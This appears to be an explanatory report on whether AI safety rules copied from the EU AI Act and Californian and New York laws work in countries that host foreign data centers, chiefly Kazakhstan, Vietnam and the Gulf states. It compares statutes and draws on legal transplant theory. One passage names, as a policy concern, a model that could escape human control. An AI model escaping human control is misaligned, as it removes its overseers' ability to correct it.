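# Judging whether copied AI safety rules work in countries that host foreign data centers

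## Background: copied AI rules, foreign data centers and what it means for a rule to work

Some countries that host, or hope to host, data centers for foreign AI companies have also adopted AI rules from the European Union (EU) or the United States. Legal scholars call this practice a legal transplant. A rule adopted this way is a borrowed rule, and the country where the data centers are located is the host state. A ministry can adapt a foreign statute in a few months, but getting a foreign company that rents data center space to change its behavior because of that statute is harder. Success depends on the data center, the company and the regulator as much as on the wording of the law.

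### What an AI data center does and who has a stake in it

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Compute is the processing power these chips supply, which AI companies use for training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's predictions. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a file of the final numbers, which the developer can copy to any other data center in the world. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests, and it continues for as long as the model has users.

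Inference works best fairly close to users, but a developer can train a model wherever there is enough electricity and may never offer it to anyone in the country where it was trained.

A foreign data center project involves at least five parties. A landowner, often the state itself, provides the site. The operator runs the data center. The tenant uses the chips, and is often a foreign AI developer that owns nothing in the country. A chip supplier, usually the American company Nvidia, sells the hardware, and for many destinations the sale requires an export license, which is a government's permission to ship controlled goods abroad. The host government grants permits and power, and sometimes owns part of the operator. These roles overlap, and large projects can involve many companies. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Sand to Silicon* (2026), counts eight in the joint venture behind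 Stargate, a data center complex in Abu Dhabi. A regulator has to know which party holds which facts. The operator can see how many chips a tenant rents and how much power they draw, but usually only the tenant knows what the chips are computing.

Companies build data centers abroad mainly to get electricity. New grid connections in the United States and Europe can take years, while some other countries can offer generating capacity, empty land and public money together. According to King & Spalding, Gulf governments host data centers because they want to diversify away from oil and gain AI capability of their own, including models that work in Arabic, and they have sovereign wealth and energy to spend on diversifying.

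The three main cases are the host states Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Kazakhstan has had a dedicated AI law in force since 18 January 2026. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI regulation, lists attracting AI investment among the law's purposes, along with transparency and safety. The UAE, where Stargate is to grow to five gigawatts, has a collection of AI decrees and guidelines, and two of its financial free zones regulate AI through amended data protection laws. Saudi Arabia, whose sovereign wealth fund is the majority owner of the AI company HUMAIN, relies on guidelines and has not yet enacted AI regulations, according to White & Case.

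### The rules that host states copy

The main template is the EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024. It classifies AI by risk and places duties mainly on providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use a system in their work.

In its overview of the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists nine banned practices at the top of the scale. They include AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, and collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion, and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The newest ban, which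 lawmakers added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Whether a system falls into the next category, high-risk, depends on its intended purpose, so the same technology can be high-risk in one product and free of duties in another. Software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or examines visa applications is high-risk, while a video game that uses AI generally is not. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs and documentation, allow for human oversight, and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. Labeling duties apply more widely. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial.

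The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which are large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build products on. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes two tiers. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. This last duty is about as close as the Act comes to regulating data centers, but it falls on the model's provider, and the data center's operator has no duty of its own here.

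The line between the tiers is a compute threshold: a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a model carries extra legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations on decimal numbers. A worked case gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a tenant rents 10,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible working rate for the chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The time to the threshold is then

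10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

This cluster draws 14 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus alone is 200 megawatts.

Exceeding the figure only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A provider can try to rebut it, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. The figure is also becoming outdated. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission now describes the number as under review and can change it without a new act of parliament. A host state that copies 10^25 into a statute without that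 power will be left with the number that was current when it copied the rule.

The EU has also changed its own dates through a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and added the newest ban. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute includes the text in its online edition of the Act as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The resulting calendar is as follows.

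| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Labeling duties; the Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on generating non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; marking of artificial content by generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
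| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys (previously 2 August 2027) |

As of December 2026, the largest part of the Act, which also affects ordinary businesses most, does not yet apply. A country that copied it promptly may already impose duties that European companies will not face for another year.

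The United States has no general federal statute of this kind, so a country copying American rules would look to two state laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. These developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has much the same design but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January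 2027. Both laws concern a handful of companies and do not cover software such as a bank's credit-scoring system.

### Four tests of a working rule

A rule works if it reaches its target, can be enforced, is enforced when someone breaks it, and changes what companies do. Each condition requires separate evidence.

A rule's reach is the set of companies, activities and places its text applies to. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the scope clause in the same edition of the Act, covers anyone who places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established. It also covers foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the EU. Neither condition depends on where the chips are. A copy that replaces "the Union" with the host state's name will therefore cover what companies sell in that state but may miss what they compute there.

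Enforceability depends on enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills, legal powers and independence that a regulator needs to apply the rule. Rich jurisdictions can lack this capacity too. The European Union postponed its high-risk duties because technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready in time, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment. A host state that has copied those rules therefore needs to show where its own standards and regulators will come from.

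A regulator's enforcement record shows whether it has ever opened a case, demanded a document, ordered a change or collected a fine. An empty record is hard to interpret because it could mean that every company complied or that nobody checked. Evidence of inspections, even ones that found nothing, helps to tell which is true.

Changed conduct is the hardest test because it requires a comparison with what the company would have done anyway. Large AI companies already follow some foreign rules at home. They may follow EU rules everywhere because a single worldwide product is cheaper than several. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, a term that also covers legislatures copying EU law. The political scientist Ben Crum separates the two and doubts that the AI Act will have the effect as strongly as the EU's data protection law did (Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). If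 a data center tenant gives the host country's ministry the same safety framework that it already publishes for California, the filing is no evidence that the host country's law achieved anything.

A rule can pass the first test and fail the last, as an invented case shows. A host state enacts a law under which anyone who trains a model on its territory with more than 10^25 operations must file a risk assessment 30 days before release or pay a fine of $2,000. A foreign tenant trains such a model on the 10,000 chips from the earlier calculation, so the law clearly applies to it. The three ministry officials handling the file have no right to see the tenant's logs, but they read about the model's release in the press, notice that no assessment has arrived, and impose the fine. At $2 per chip per hour, the tenant has spent about $14 million on the training run, some 7,000 times the fine. It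 pays and releases its next model without an assessment too. The ministry can report a law in force, a violation found and a penalty collected, even though the company has not changed its behavior.

### Two aims that a rule may serve

Even a rule that passes all four tests works only for a particular purpose, and AI rules tend to have one of two. The first is to protect residents from AI used on them locally, such as a system that rejects loan applications, a camera that picks faces out of a crowd, or a fake video. Most of the EU Act serves this purpose, through its bans, high-risk duties and labeling rules. The second is to control dangerous development on local chips. The worry is that a model could help people carry out chemical or biological attacks or large cyberattacks, or could escape human control, and the harm may fall anywhere in the world. The EU's duties for models with systemic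 risk and the two American laws serve this second purpose.

A copied rule can serve one aim well and be useless for the other. If a host state adopts the EU's high-risk rules and enforces them vigorously, its residents may get fairer decisions from banks and employers, while a foreign tenant in a local data center trains a model for customers on another continent and never comes within the rules. The EU's scope clause makes this outcome more likely because it excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into use, apart from testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The first exclusion matters less in Europe than it might elsewhere, since a developer that trains a powerful model usually wants to sell it to Europeans eventually and must then meet the general-purpose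 duties. A smaller market gives a developer much less reason to come within its rules. Conversely, a faithful copy of SB 53 would do nothing for a resident whom a scoring program has wrongly refused a loan.

The two aims also differ in how a regulator finds out about a problem. People who lose a job or a loan to a faulty system have a reason to complain, and their complaints alert the regulator. A dangerous training run could happen without anyone in the host state noticing, so the regulator would have to look for it in a building the operator controls and in records the tenant keeps.

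## Trace what was copied and what was left out

Two laws can share a structure but require different things. Kazakhstan's AI law and the EU's AI Act both sort AI by risk, ban some practices and require labels, but the EU Act has 113 articles and the Kazakh law 31. Before testing the Kazakh law, an evaluator has to find out which EU rules its drafters copied, changed or left out.

### How to compare two texts

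A reader can trace the changes by setting the two texts side by side and marking each provision as copied, altered, dropped or added. Both texts have to be read in full to find everything the drafters dropped or added. For provisions that appear in both, the comparison covers whom they bind, what triggers them, what exceptions they have and what follows a breach, because adding an open-ended exception changes the effect of a ban even if the rest of its wording stays the same.

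The comparison should use the enacted text, because bills can change late. *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*, an analysis by the law firm GRATA International on Legal 500, compares the AI Act with the bill that Kazakhstan's lower house approved at first reading on 14 May 2025. That bill banned building recognition databases by scraping faces from the internet, and it banned live biometric identification in public places unless another law allowed it. *About the Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"* (Turetskiy, 2025) reports that the Senate later returned the bill to the lower house with amendments. The law that President Tokayev signed on 17 November 2025 contains neither ban.

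A provision missing from one statute may appear in another, so "dropped" is a provisional label until someone has checked the companion laws. In Kazakhstan, the president signed Law No. 231-VIII on the same day, amending eleven older statutes. According to a second Legal 500 article, by the law firm Vakhidov & Partners, the law adds both missing restrictions, in looser form, to the data protection law.

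Similar wording does not prove copying either. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that the AI Act took its own definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so a legislature that uses the same definition may never have consulted the EU Act. An unusual phrase or sequence of steps that appears in only one possible source is stronger evidence. Kazakhstan's article on risk management, for example, describes a continuous process, planned and carried out over a system's entire life cycle, that considers the intended purpose and then foreseeable misuse, and ends with "appropriate and targeted" measures. The EU's article on risk management has the same elements in the same order.

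### Kazakhstan's bans and their exceptions

Article 17 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven forbidden capabilities, which the table compares with the nine EU bans. The official legal database publishes an English translation of the statute.

| Practice | EU AI Act | Kazakh law | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people | Ban, if significant harm is likely | Ban, with a lower bar for harm | Altered |
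| Exploiting vulnerability | Ban covering age, disability and social or economic situation | Ban covering age, disability, social status and "any other circumstances" | Altered |
| Social scoring | Ban, if it leads to unrelated or disproportionate ill-treatment | Ban, unless another law allows it | Altered |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban on inferring traits such as race or religion | Ban only where the purpose is discrimination | Altered |
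| Recognizing emotions | Ban at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban everywhere without consent, unless another law allows it | Altered |
| Scraping faces for databases | Ban | Restriction in the data protection law | Altered |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Ban with narrow exceptions | Permission in the data protection law for broad public purposes | Altered |
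| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Ban, if based only on profiling | Nothing | Dropped |
| Generating sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | Ban, since December 2026 | Nothing specific | Postdates the copy |
| Processing personal data illegally | Not on the list | Ban | Added |
| Producing output that other laws forbid | Not on the list | Ban | Added |

*Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026), an analysis by two lawyers at the Kazakh firm AEQUITAS, finds the bans broadly consistent with the European approach. That is fair for the subjects covered, but the exceptions differ much more. An EU employer may not use software that reads workers' emotions even if every worker agrees, because lawmakers assumed that an employee cannot easily refuse. A Kazakh employer may use it if the workers consent. Kazakhstan's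 ban on social scoring is stricter than the EU's on its face, since it applies even when the scoring leads to no ill-treatment, but any other Kazakh law can create an exception.

The rule on facial recognition changed most. EU law lets police use it live in public only for a short list of purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or stopping an imminent terrorist attack, and normally requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use. The amended Kazakh data protection law allows biometric identification in public places to protect the constitutional order, public order, rights and freedoms, or the health and morals of the population. It also binds private companies, which otherwise need the person's consent, but a government could still reasonably read "public order" to allow facial recognition cameras on every square.

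The two added bans do little. They forbid AI from doing what other laws already forbid everyone to do.

### Risk degrees, yearly reviews and labels

Kazakhstan kept the EU's idea of risk levels but assigns systems to them differently. The EU classifies a system mainly by its purpose, while Article 17 of the Kazakh law classifies it by what would happen if it broke down or stopped. A system is minimal risk if its "disruption or termination" would barely affect its users, and medium risk if the failure would make their work less efficient or cause them moral or material damage. It is high risk if the failure could lead to an emergency or seriously harm the economy, defense, infrastructure or people's lives. The owner decides the level, under the rules that already classify the country's other information technology.

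The two tests give opposite answers when applied to a bank. Suppose its loan-scoring software rejects people from one region too often. If the software goes offline, clerks assess the applications by hand and the bank loses some time. The software is therefore a medium risk at most under the Kazakh test, but the EU classifies it as high-risk because it decides who gets credit. The EU expressly leaves fraud detection out of the high-risk credit category, but if stopping the bank's fraud detection system would freeze payments across the country, Kazakh law would put it in the highest degree of risk. The Kazakh test suits a power grid or a payment network, but it misses harm from software that runs exactly as its owner intended, unless "disruption" is stretched to include biased results.

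The test fits a foreign AI model in training even less well. If a training run in a Kazakh data center stopped, the developer would lose money, but no user would lose a service. If the classification applies to an unfinished model at all, the model would be classed as minimal risk, whatever it could do once complete.

The yearly review in Article 18 of the Kazakh law comes from the EU's risk management article. EU law requires regular review without naming an interval, while the Kazakh law requires it at least once a year. The EU duty applies only to high-risk systems. The Kazakh article has no such limit, so the owner of a spam filter must identify its risks, assess them and update the assessment every year. Kazakh drafters also left out the EU requirement to use data collected after a system's release in the assessment.

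The law leaves out the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Instead, ministries compile lists of "trusted" high-risk systems, and owners can apply to have a system listed after an audit. Khamidullina and Greshnikov add that high-risk systems classified as critical infrastructure must undergo an audit regardless. The law also adds a scale of autonomy that has no EU model. The scale runs from systems that only advise a person to those whose decisions nobody can correct, and the law leaves the rules for the most autonomous systems to future laws.

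Kazakhstan's labeling rules are closer to the EU original. Anyone who distributes AI-made images, video, sound or text that imitates a person or shows events that never happened must add a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can notice. The EU splits these tasks between the provider, who marks the file, and the deployer, who discloses a fake, and it relaxes the disclosure requirement for art and satire. Kazakhstan gives both tasks to the system's owner or holder and has no exception for art. It also requires businesses to tell users when AI has produced or provided goods, works or services. Read literally, this could require a bakery that plans its production with AI to tell its customers. These rules have applied since 18 January 2026, more than six months before the EU's labeling duties began.

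### The missing duties on general-purpose models

A reader can check whether a statute has copied the EU's rules for general-purpose models by looking for four things: a definition of such models, a compute threshold or a substitute for one, duties on whoever trains the model, and a duty to report serious incidents. The Kazakh law has none of them. It defines an AI model as a software product "developed to perform specialized tasks", which is nearly the opposite of a general-purpose model. Khamidullina and Greshnikov observe that the law does not define the developer's role. It places its duties on owners, holders and users.

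The one rule that covers training, Article 23, lets developers train models on copyrighted works only if the author has not prohibited it in machine-readable form. EU copyright law has had a similar opt-out since 2019, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect it. Kazakhstan copied nothing that would control dangerous development, so a foreign tenant training a language model there would face a rule about copyright but none about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

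### Vietnam: the EU's structure with more room for officials

Vietnam, whose National Assembly passed Law No. 134/2025 on 10 December 2025, copied more of the EU Act's provisions. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) describes many of the law's concepts as lifted from the EU. The law, translated in full on the government's news portal in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives providers and deployers duties like those of their EU counterparts. It also requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, logs, human oversight, machine-readable marks on generated content, and reports of serious incidents. Its medium-risk tier covers systems that may confuse people who do not realize they are dealing with AI, much as the EU's transparency duties do. Unlike Kazakhstan, Vietnam kept a separate definition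 of the developer, which includes anyone who trains a model.

Vietnam's AI law copies only some of the EU's bans. Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* reported that a November 2025 draft had a class of "unacceptable-risk" systems. The final law has no such class, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, and lists prohibited acts instead. Article 7 keeps the EU's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, but has no specific ban on social scoring, emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric data or live facial recognition. It adds bans on fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order, on disabling human oversight, and on using AI to commit any act that the law already prohibits.

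Vietnam's AI law leaves much of its substance to later regulations and official decisions. In MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*, Vy Ngo Nguyen Thao counts 17 articles, out of 35, that leave details to later government regulations. The prime minister decides which systems are high-risk. The ministry can demand that a provider reclassify a system or suspend it, and agencies can reduce or waive duties for companies that take part in supervised trials. The European Commission can also amend the EU's high-risk list, but the original list is in the EU's AI Act, which also sets the criteria for any changes.

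Official discretion has let Vietnam move quickly. VGP's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026) announced a list covering education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, transport and the courts. The list took effect on 15 August 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026), about sixteen months before the EU's equivalent duties apply. Officials who can rewrite a list can also correct an outdated compute threshold. But companies cannot tell from the statute what officials may ask of them next year, and ministers could use terms such as "public order" against critics.

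Vietnam's rules on outside assessment differ less from the EU's than Thao argues. Thao says Vietnam bypasses the outside assessments that the EU requires for many high-risk systems, but Vietnam's Article 13 requires certification by an outside body for systems on a special list. It lets other providers assess themselves, as the EU Act does for most high-risk providers.

Vietnam's rules on general-purpose models are close to Kazakhstan's. The statute mentions these models only as something the state will fund and build. The implementing decree requires providers to classify systems, and it takes a model into account only when the model is a component of a specific system, according to Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. Nothing requires a company that trains a powerful model to test it for dangerous abilities before release.

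### Gulf guidelines, and little from the United States

The Gulf states offer less to compare, because most of what they have published is advice. The UAE's 2024 charter on AI sets out twelve principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight, but no penalties. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority issued ethics principles in 2023 that use the EU's scale of four risk levels, from little or no risk up to unacceptable risk, but companies adopt them voluntarily. The binding exceptions are in data protection law, including a regulation in Dubai's financial free zone on personal data that autonomous systems process. In the four-way marking, the Gulf states copied the EU's vocabulary without its legal force.

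*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a wider sample. It examines the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the UAE, Dubai and its financial center, for provisions on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting that bear on general-purpose AI. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required model developers by law to have their models evaluated. The sample did not include Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan or Vietnam, but the finding also holds for Kazakhstan and Vietnam, based on the texts of their laws.

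Kazakhstan, Vietnam and the Gulf states have copied almost nothing from American law. Neither the Kazakh nor the Vietnamese statute sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, requires a published framework for catastrophic risks, or singles out developers by revenue. Vietnam does have a duty to report serious incidents, but it resembles the EU's. Timing partly explains the lack of American rules, since California enacted its law only weeks before Kazakhstan enacted its own. Almada notes that American lawyers have even described Colorado's AI Act as influenced by the EU's approach.

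### Why states copy

Access to the European market, the usual explanation for copying EU rules, is a weaker reason to copy the AI Act than to copy the EU's data protection law. Under the data protection law, the European Commission can recognize a country's rules as adequate, which lets personal data flow there freely, so a government gains something by copying. The AI Act offers governments no such status. A Kazakh company that sells AI in Europe must comply with the EU Act whether or not Kazakhstan copies it.

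Companies might still push their government to copy the EU's AI rules. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan firms that export to the EU will bear the cost of its AI rules, see local rivals avoiding that cost, and lobby their government to impose the same rules on everyone. No such lobbying had yet happened there. The prediction also depends on a country having its own AI exporters, and a country that rents land and power to foreign ones may have none. Thao suggests a less direct trade motive for Vietnam, which has a free trade agreement with the EU and wants to look like a reliable partner.

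A country can gain prestige from an AI law even if it has no exporters. Kazakhstan could present its law as the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc with Russia and three other states. Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan* quotes its ministry on a "responsible, safe and human-centric" model. According to Thao, Vietnam's leaders want the country to help make global rules as well as follow them.

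Reassuring investors is the motive most relevant to data centers. Vietnam competes with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand for technology investment, and Thao argues that a formal law gives companies a predictable legal path. Kazakhstan also wants its law to attract investment. But investors who want predictability care about knowing the rules, and they may prefer rules that require little. A familiar risk-based law with no duties on model developers would suit them well.

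Some governments also get outside help with drafting. Chowdhury and Das (2026), two former Bangladeshi civil servants, report in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that UNESCO and the German development agency GIZ worked with Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh on AI policy. Bangladesh's policy, from early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies and mandatory impact assessments, and Chowdhury and Das say it reads like something Brussels might produce. Google committed $2.1 million to Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, which drew on a Google report recommending that organizations adopt cloud services first. That advice favors Google's own cloud business. These cases concern strategies and policies more than statutes, and they show who was involved but not who wrote which line. Still, if a provision favors cloud or data center companies and has no equivalent in the EU Act, it is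 worth finding out who proposed it.

### Whether the EU forces its rules on others

Some critics deny that states choose to copy at all. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a January 2026 paper from ITIF, a think tank that opposes much EU technology regulation, calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries need European trade, investment and data flows, and that EU laws apply to foreign companies that serve Europeans, so a government that refuses to align risks its companies' access to a large market. If it aligns, it adopts rules that it had no part in writing and that its firms and regulators can hardly afford. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* makes a similar charge and warns of a wider gap between rich and poor countries.

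The charge has some force for data protection, where the Commission alone decides which countries receive the reward. The AI Act includes no comparable way to influence governments, and the evidence on AI weakens the charge. ITIF itself reports that India and South Africa chose not to adopt rules like the AI Act's, even though, by its estimate, the EU accounts for 40 percent of South Africa's e-commerce trade. It adds that policymakers elsewhere favor lighter rules partly because conformity with the EU is "no longer essential". A government under pressure to match the EU would also be unlikely to drop the conformity assessment, as Kazakhstan did, or leave out the bans on social scoring and live facial recognition, as Vietnam did.

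EU policymakers wanted the Act to serve as a blueprint for the world, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, but hoping other countries will copy a law is different from forcing them to. The remaining complaint, that the Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in Europe even though their governments had no vote on it, is true whether or not those governments copy anything.

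### How widely the AI Act has spread

Before the EU AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought that large American companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to follow EU rules outside Europe. By March 2025, Almada expected the Act to have less influence than the EU's data protection law, because many countries lack the expertise to apply such a complex statute and some governments choose local solutions.

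Anda Bologa argued most strongly that the Act has few imitators, in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. She found that Peru had AI laws echoing the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches, and South Korea had borrowed the language of risk and transparency without the heavy inspection before launch. Bologa attributes the lack of imitators to the Act's complexity, its arrival ahead of international agreements, and the cost of compliance before a product can be sold.

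Some of Bologa's examples of countries following the EU AI Act are weaker than they look. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Peru passed the AI law that ITIF counts as a copy in July 2023, a year before the EU Act came into force, so its drafters could have drawn only on the EU's proposals. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law because it belongs to the European Economic Area, which routinely adopts EU single-market rules.

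Kazakhstan and Vietnam have legislated since Bologa wrote, so Bologa's count of imitators is out of date. ITIF also lists a Turkish draft and the Brazilian bill, which the Senate approved in December 2024 and which was still before the lower house in January 2026. Schwab and colleagues describe Kenya and Nigeria as drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in their sample. The Act therefore has a good number of imitators, but it is still far from a world standard. Bologa's explanation holds up better than the count. The Kazakh drafters cut cost and complexity, and Vietnam kept the outline while leaving the expensive details for officials to settle later. Crum's alternative to the Brussels effect, in which the Act is one approach among several that governments adapt and learn from, describes both laws better than "copy" does.

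It is also disputed whether companies will apply EU rules outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI companies can easily serve Europe and the rest of the world differently. Data protection law made companies rebuild their systems, and running two versions was expensive, but an AI company can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that adjusting a model for each market costs too much. If they are right, a tenant that trains in Kazakhstan and sells in Europe may take those measures in Kazakhstan too, even though the Kazakh legislature never copied the EU rule behind them.

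## Set expectations from the theory of borrowed law

Host states' AI laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so an evaluator has to judge them partly by what usually happens to borrowed rules. Comparative lawyers have argued about this since the 1970s, and their theories lead to different forecasts for a rule copied from the EU.

*Terminology Matters* (Ferreri and DiMatteo, 2020) ranks legal borrowings by depth, from a whole legal tradition down to a single word. The United States took over English common law, Turkey adopted the Swiss Civil Code, Louisiana kept French law for sales, and China took only the principle of good faith. On this scale, Kazakhstan and Vietnam borrowed rules and concepts from the EU's AI Act, while the Gulf states borrowed mostly words for their guidelines.

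### Copying as the normal way law changes

In *Legal Transplants* (1993, first edition 1974), the Scottish legal historian Alan Watson argues that most legal change is copying, and rejects the common belief that a society's laws grow out of its own life. Lawyers need authority for whatever they propose, and a rule that already exists elsewhere provides it. His best example is a set of rules on the property of married couples, which passed from the Visigoths, a Germanic people of the early Middle Ages, to the whole Iberian Peninsula, then from Spain to California, and from California to other western American states. These societies had little else in common. Watson thought it would be fairly easy to write one basic code of private law for the entire Western world.

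Watson's evidence is strongest for private law, the rules on contracts, property and family. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, cites research by the legal scholar William Ewald on the American Revolution, which roughly confirmed Watson's view for private law but found that public law had changed for political reasons. AI regulation is mostly public law, and it has no effect until a ministry or agency applies it. Watson also wanted comparative lawyers to study whether similar rules exist, not how they operate in society, so an unused statute would count as a successful transplant. An evaluator who wants to know whether a rule changes what companies do learns mainly from Watson that close copies are common and easy to make, so finding one proves little.

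### Political power and the rules that take

In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974), Otto Kahn-Freund agreed that rules cross borders but thought that some cross far more easily than others. He compared borrowed rules to spare parts. A carburetor works in any car of the right model if the mechanic installs it properly, but a body may reject a transplanted kidney. Most rules fall somewhere between the two. International standards for a shipowner's liability are close to the carburetor, while rules that distribute power, such as those on courts and procedure, are close to the kidney.

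The French philosopher Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that laws depend on a nation's climate, religion, wealth and customs, so one nation's laws could suit another only by great coincidence. Kahn-Freund replied that industry, cities and mass media had made countries more alike in these respects, while their politics had grown further apart. Divorce law was evidence for his view. Although it is closely tied to religion and custom, reforms spread from Australia and New Zealand to England within about a decade. Ireland, where the Catholic hierarchy had political power, kept its constitutional ban on divorce. A government that wants to borrow a rule should therefore ask how much the rule depends on a distribution of power that its own country does not share.

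His main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which took much of its content from American labor law. The Act treated agreements between unions and employers as contracts and restricted the closed shop, a workplace that employs only union members. American union agreements were usually formal documents for one plant, written so that a court could interpret them, while British ones were often resolutions of a standing committee in continuing bargaining. Much of what mattered in Britain was unwritten custom. The Act also let a court decide which union an employer had to recognize. Kahn-Freund considered that a policy decision, for which ministers should answer to Parliament. He said in June 1973 that success would be an almost unbelievable coincidence, and Parliament repealed the Act the following year.

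Protection against unfair dismissal, which Britain had adapted from German law, was the one part that survived the repeal. It set a standard for employment, a relationship that exists in every industrial country, and Kahn-Freund thought such standards could be transferred successfully between countries. Lawmakers still weakened the German rule. A German court could reinstate a dismissed worker, but a British worker could claim only compensation because English lawyers held on to an old doctrine against enforcing employment contracts.

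Kahn-Freund's test is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. France's system of administrative courts spread to many European countries even though it distributes power. He explained this by "favourable conditions" but didn't say how to recognize them beforehand. Teubner adds that Kahn-Freund was writing during the Cold War and overrated politics. Some rules depend much more on how an economy, an industry or a technology works than on politics.

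The split between the two halves of the 1971 Act is still useful for AI. A ban on software that exploits children resembles the dismissal rule, since it sets a standard for a situation that arises everywhere. The system of supervision is closer to the union rules. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* (Musthafa and Arundhati, 2025) describes the AI Act as sharing governance between EU institutions and national bodies, with companies, civil society and academics taking part. Copying the text does not give a country these bodies or their independence.

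### The same words with another meaning

Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer at the Sorbonne, argued in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997) that rules cannot be moved from one country to another. In his view, a rule consists of words plus the meaning that a community of interpreters gives them. Judges, officials and lawyers acquire their way of reading through language, schooling and legal training, mostly without noticing. A country that copies another's rule therefore gets at best "a meaningless form of words", and its own interpreters give those words a different meaning, which makes them a different rule.

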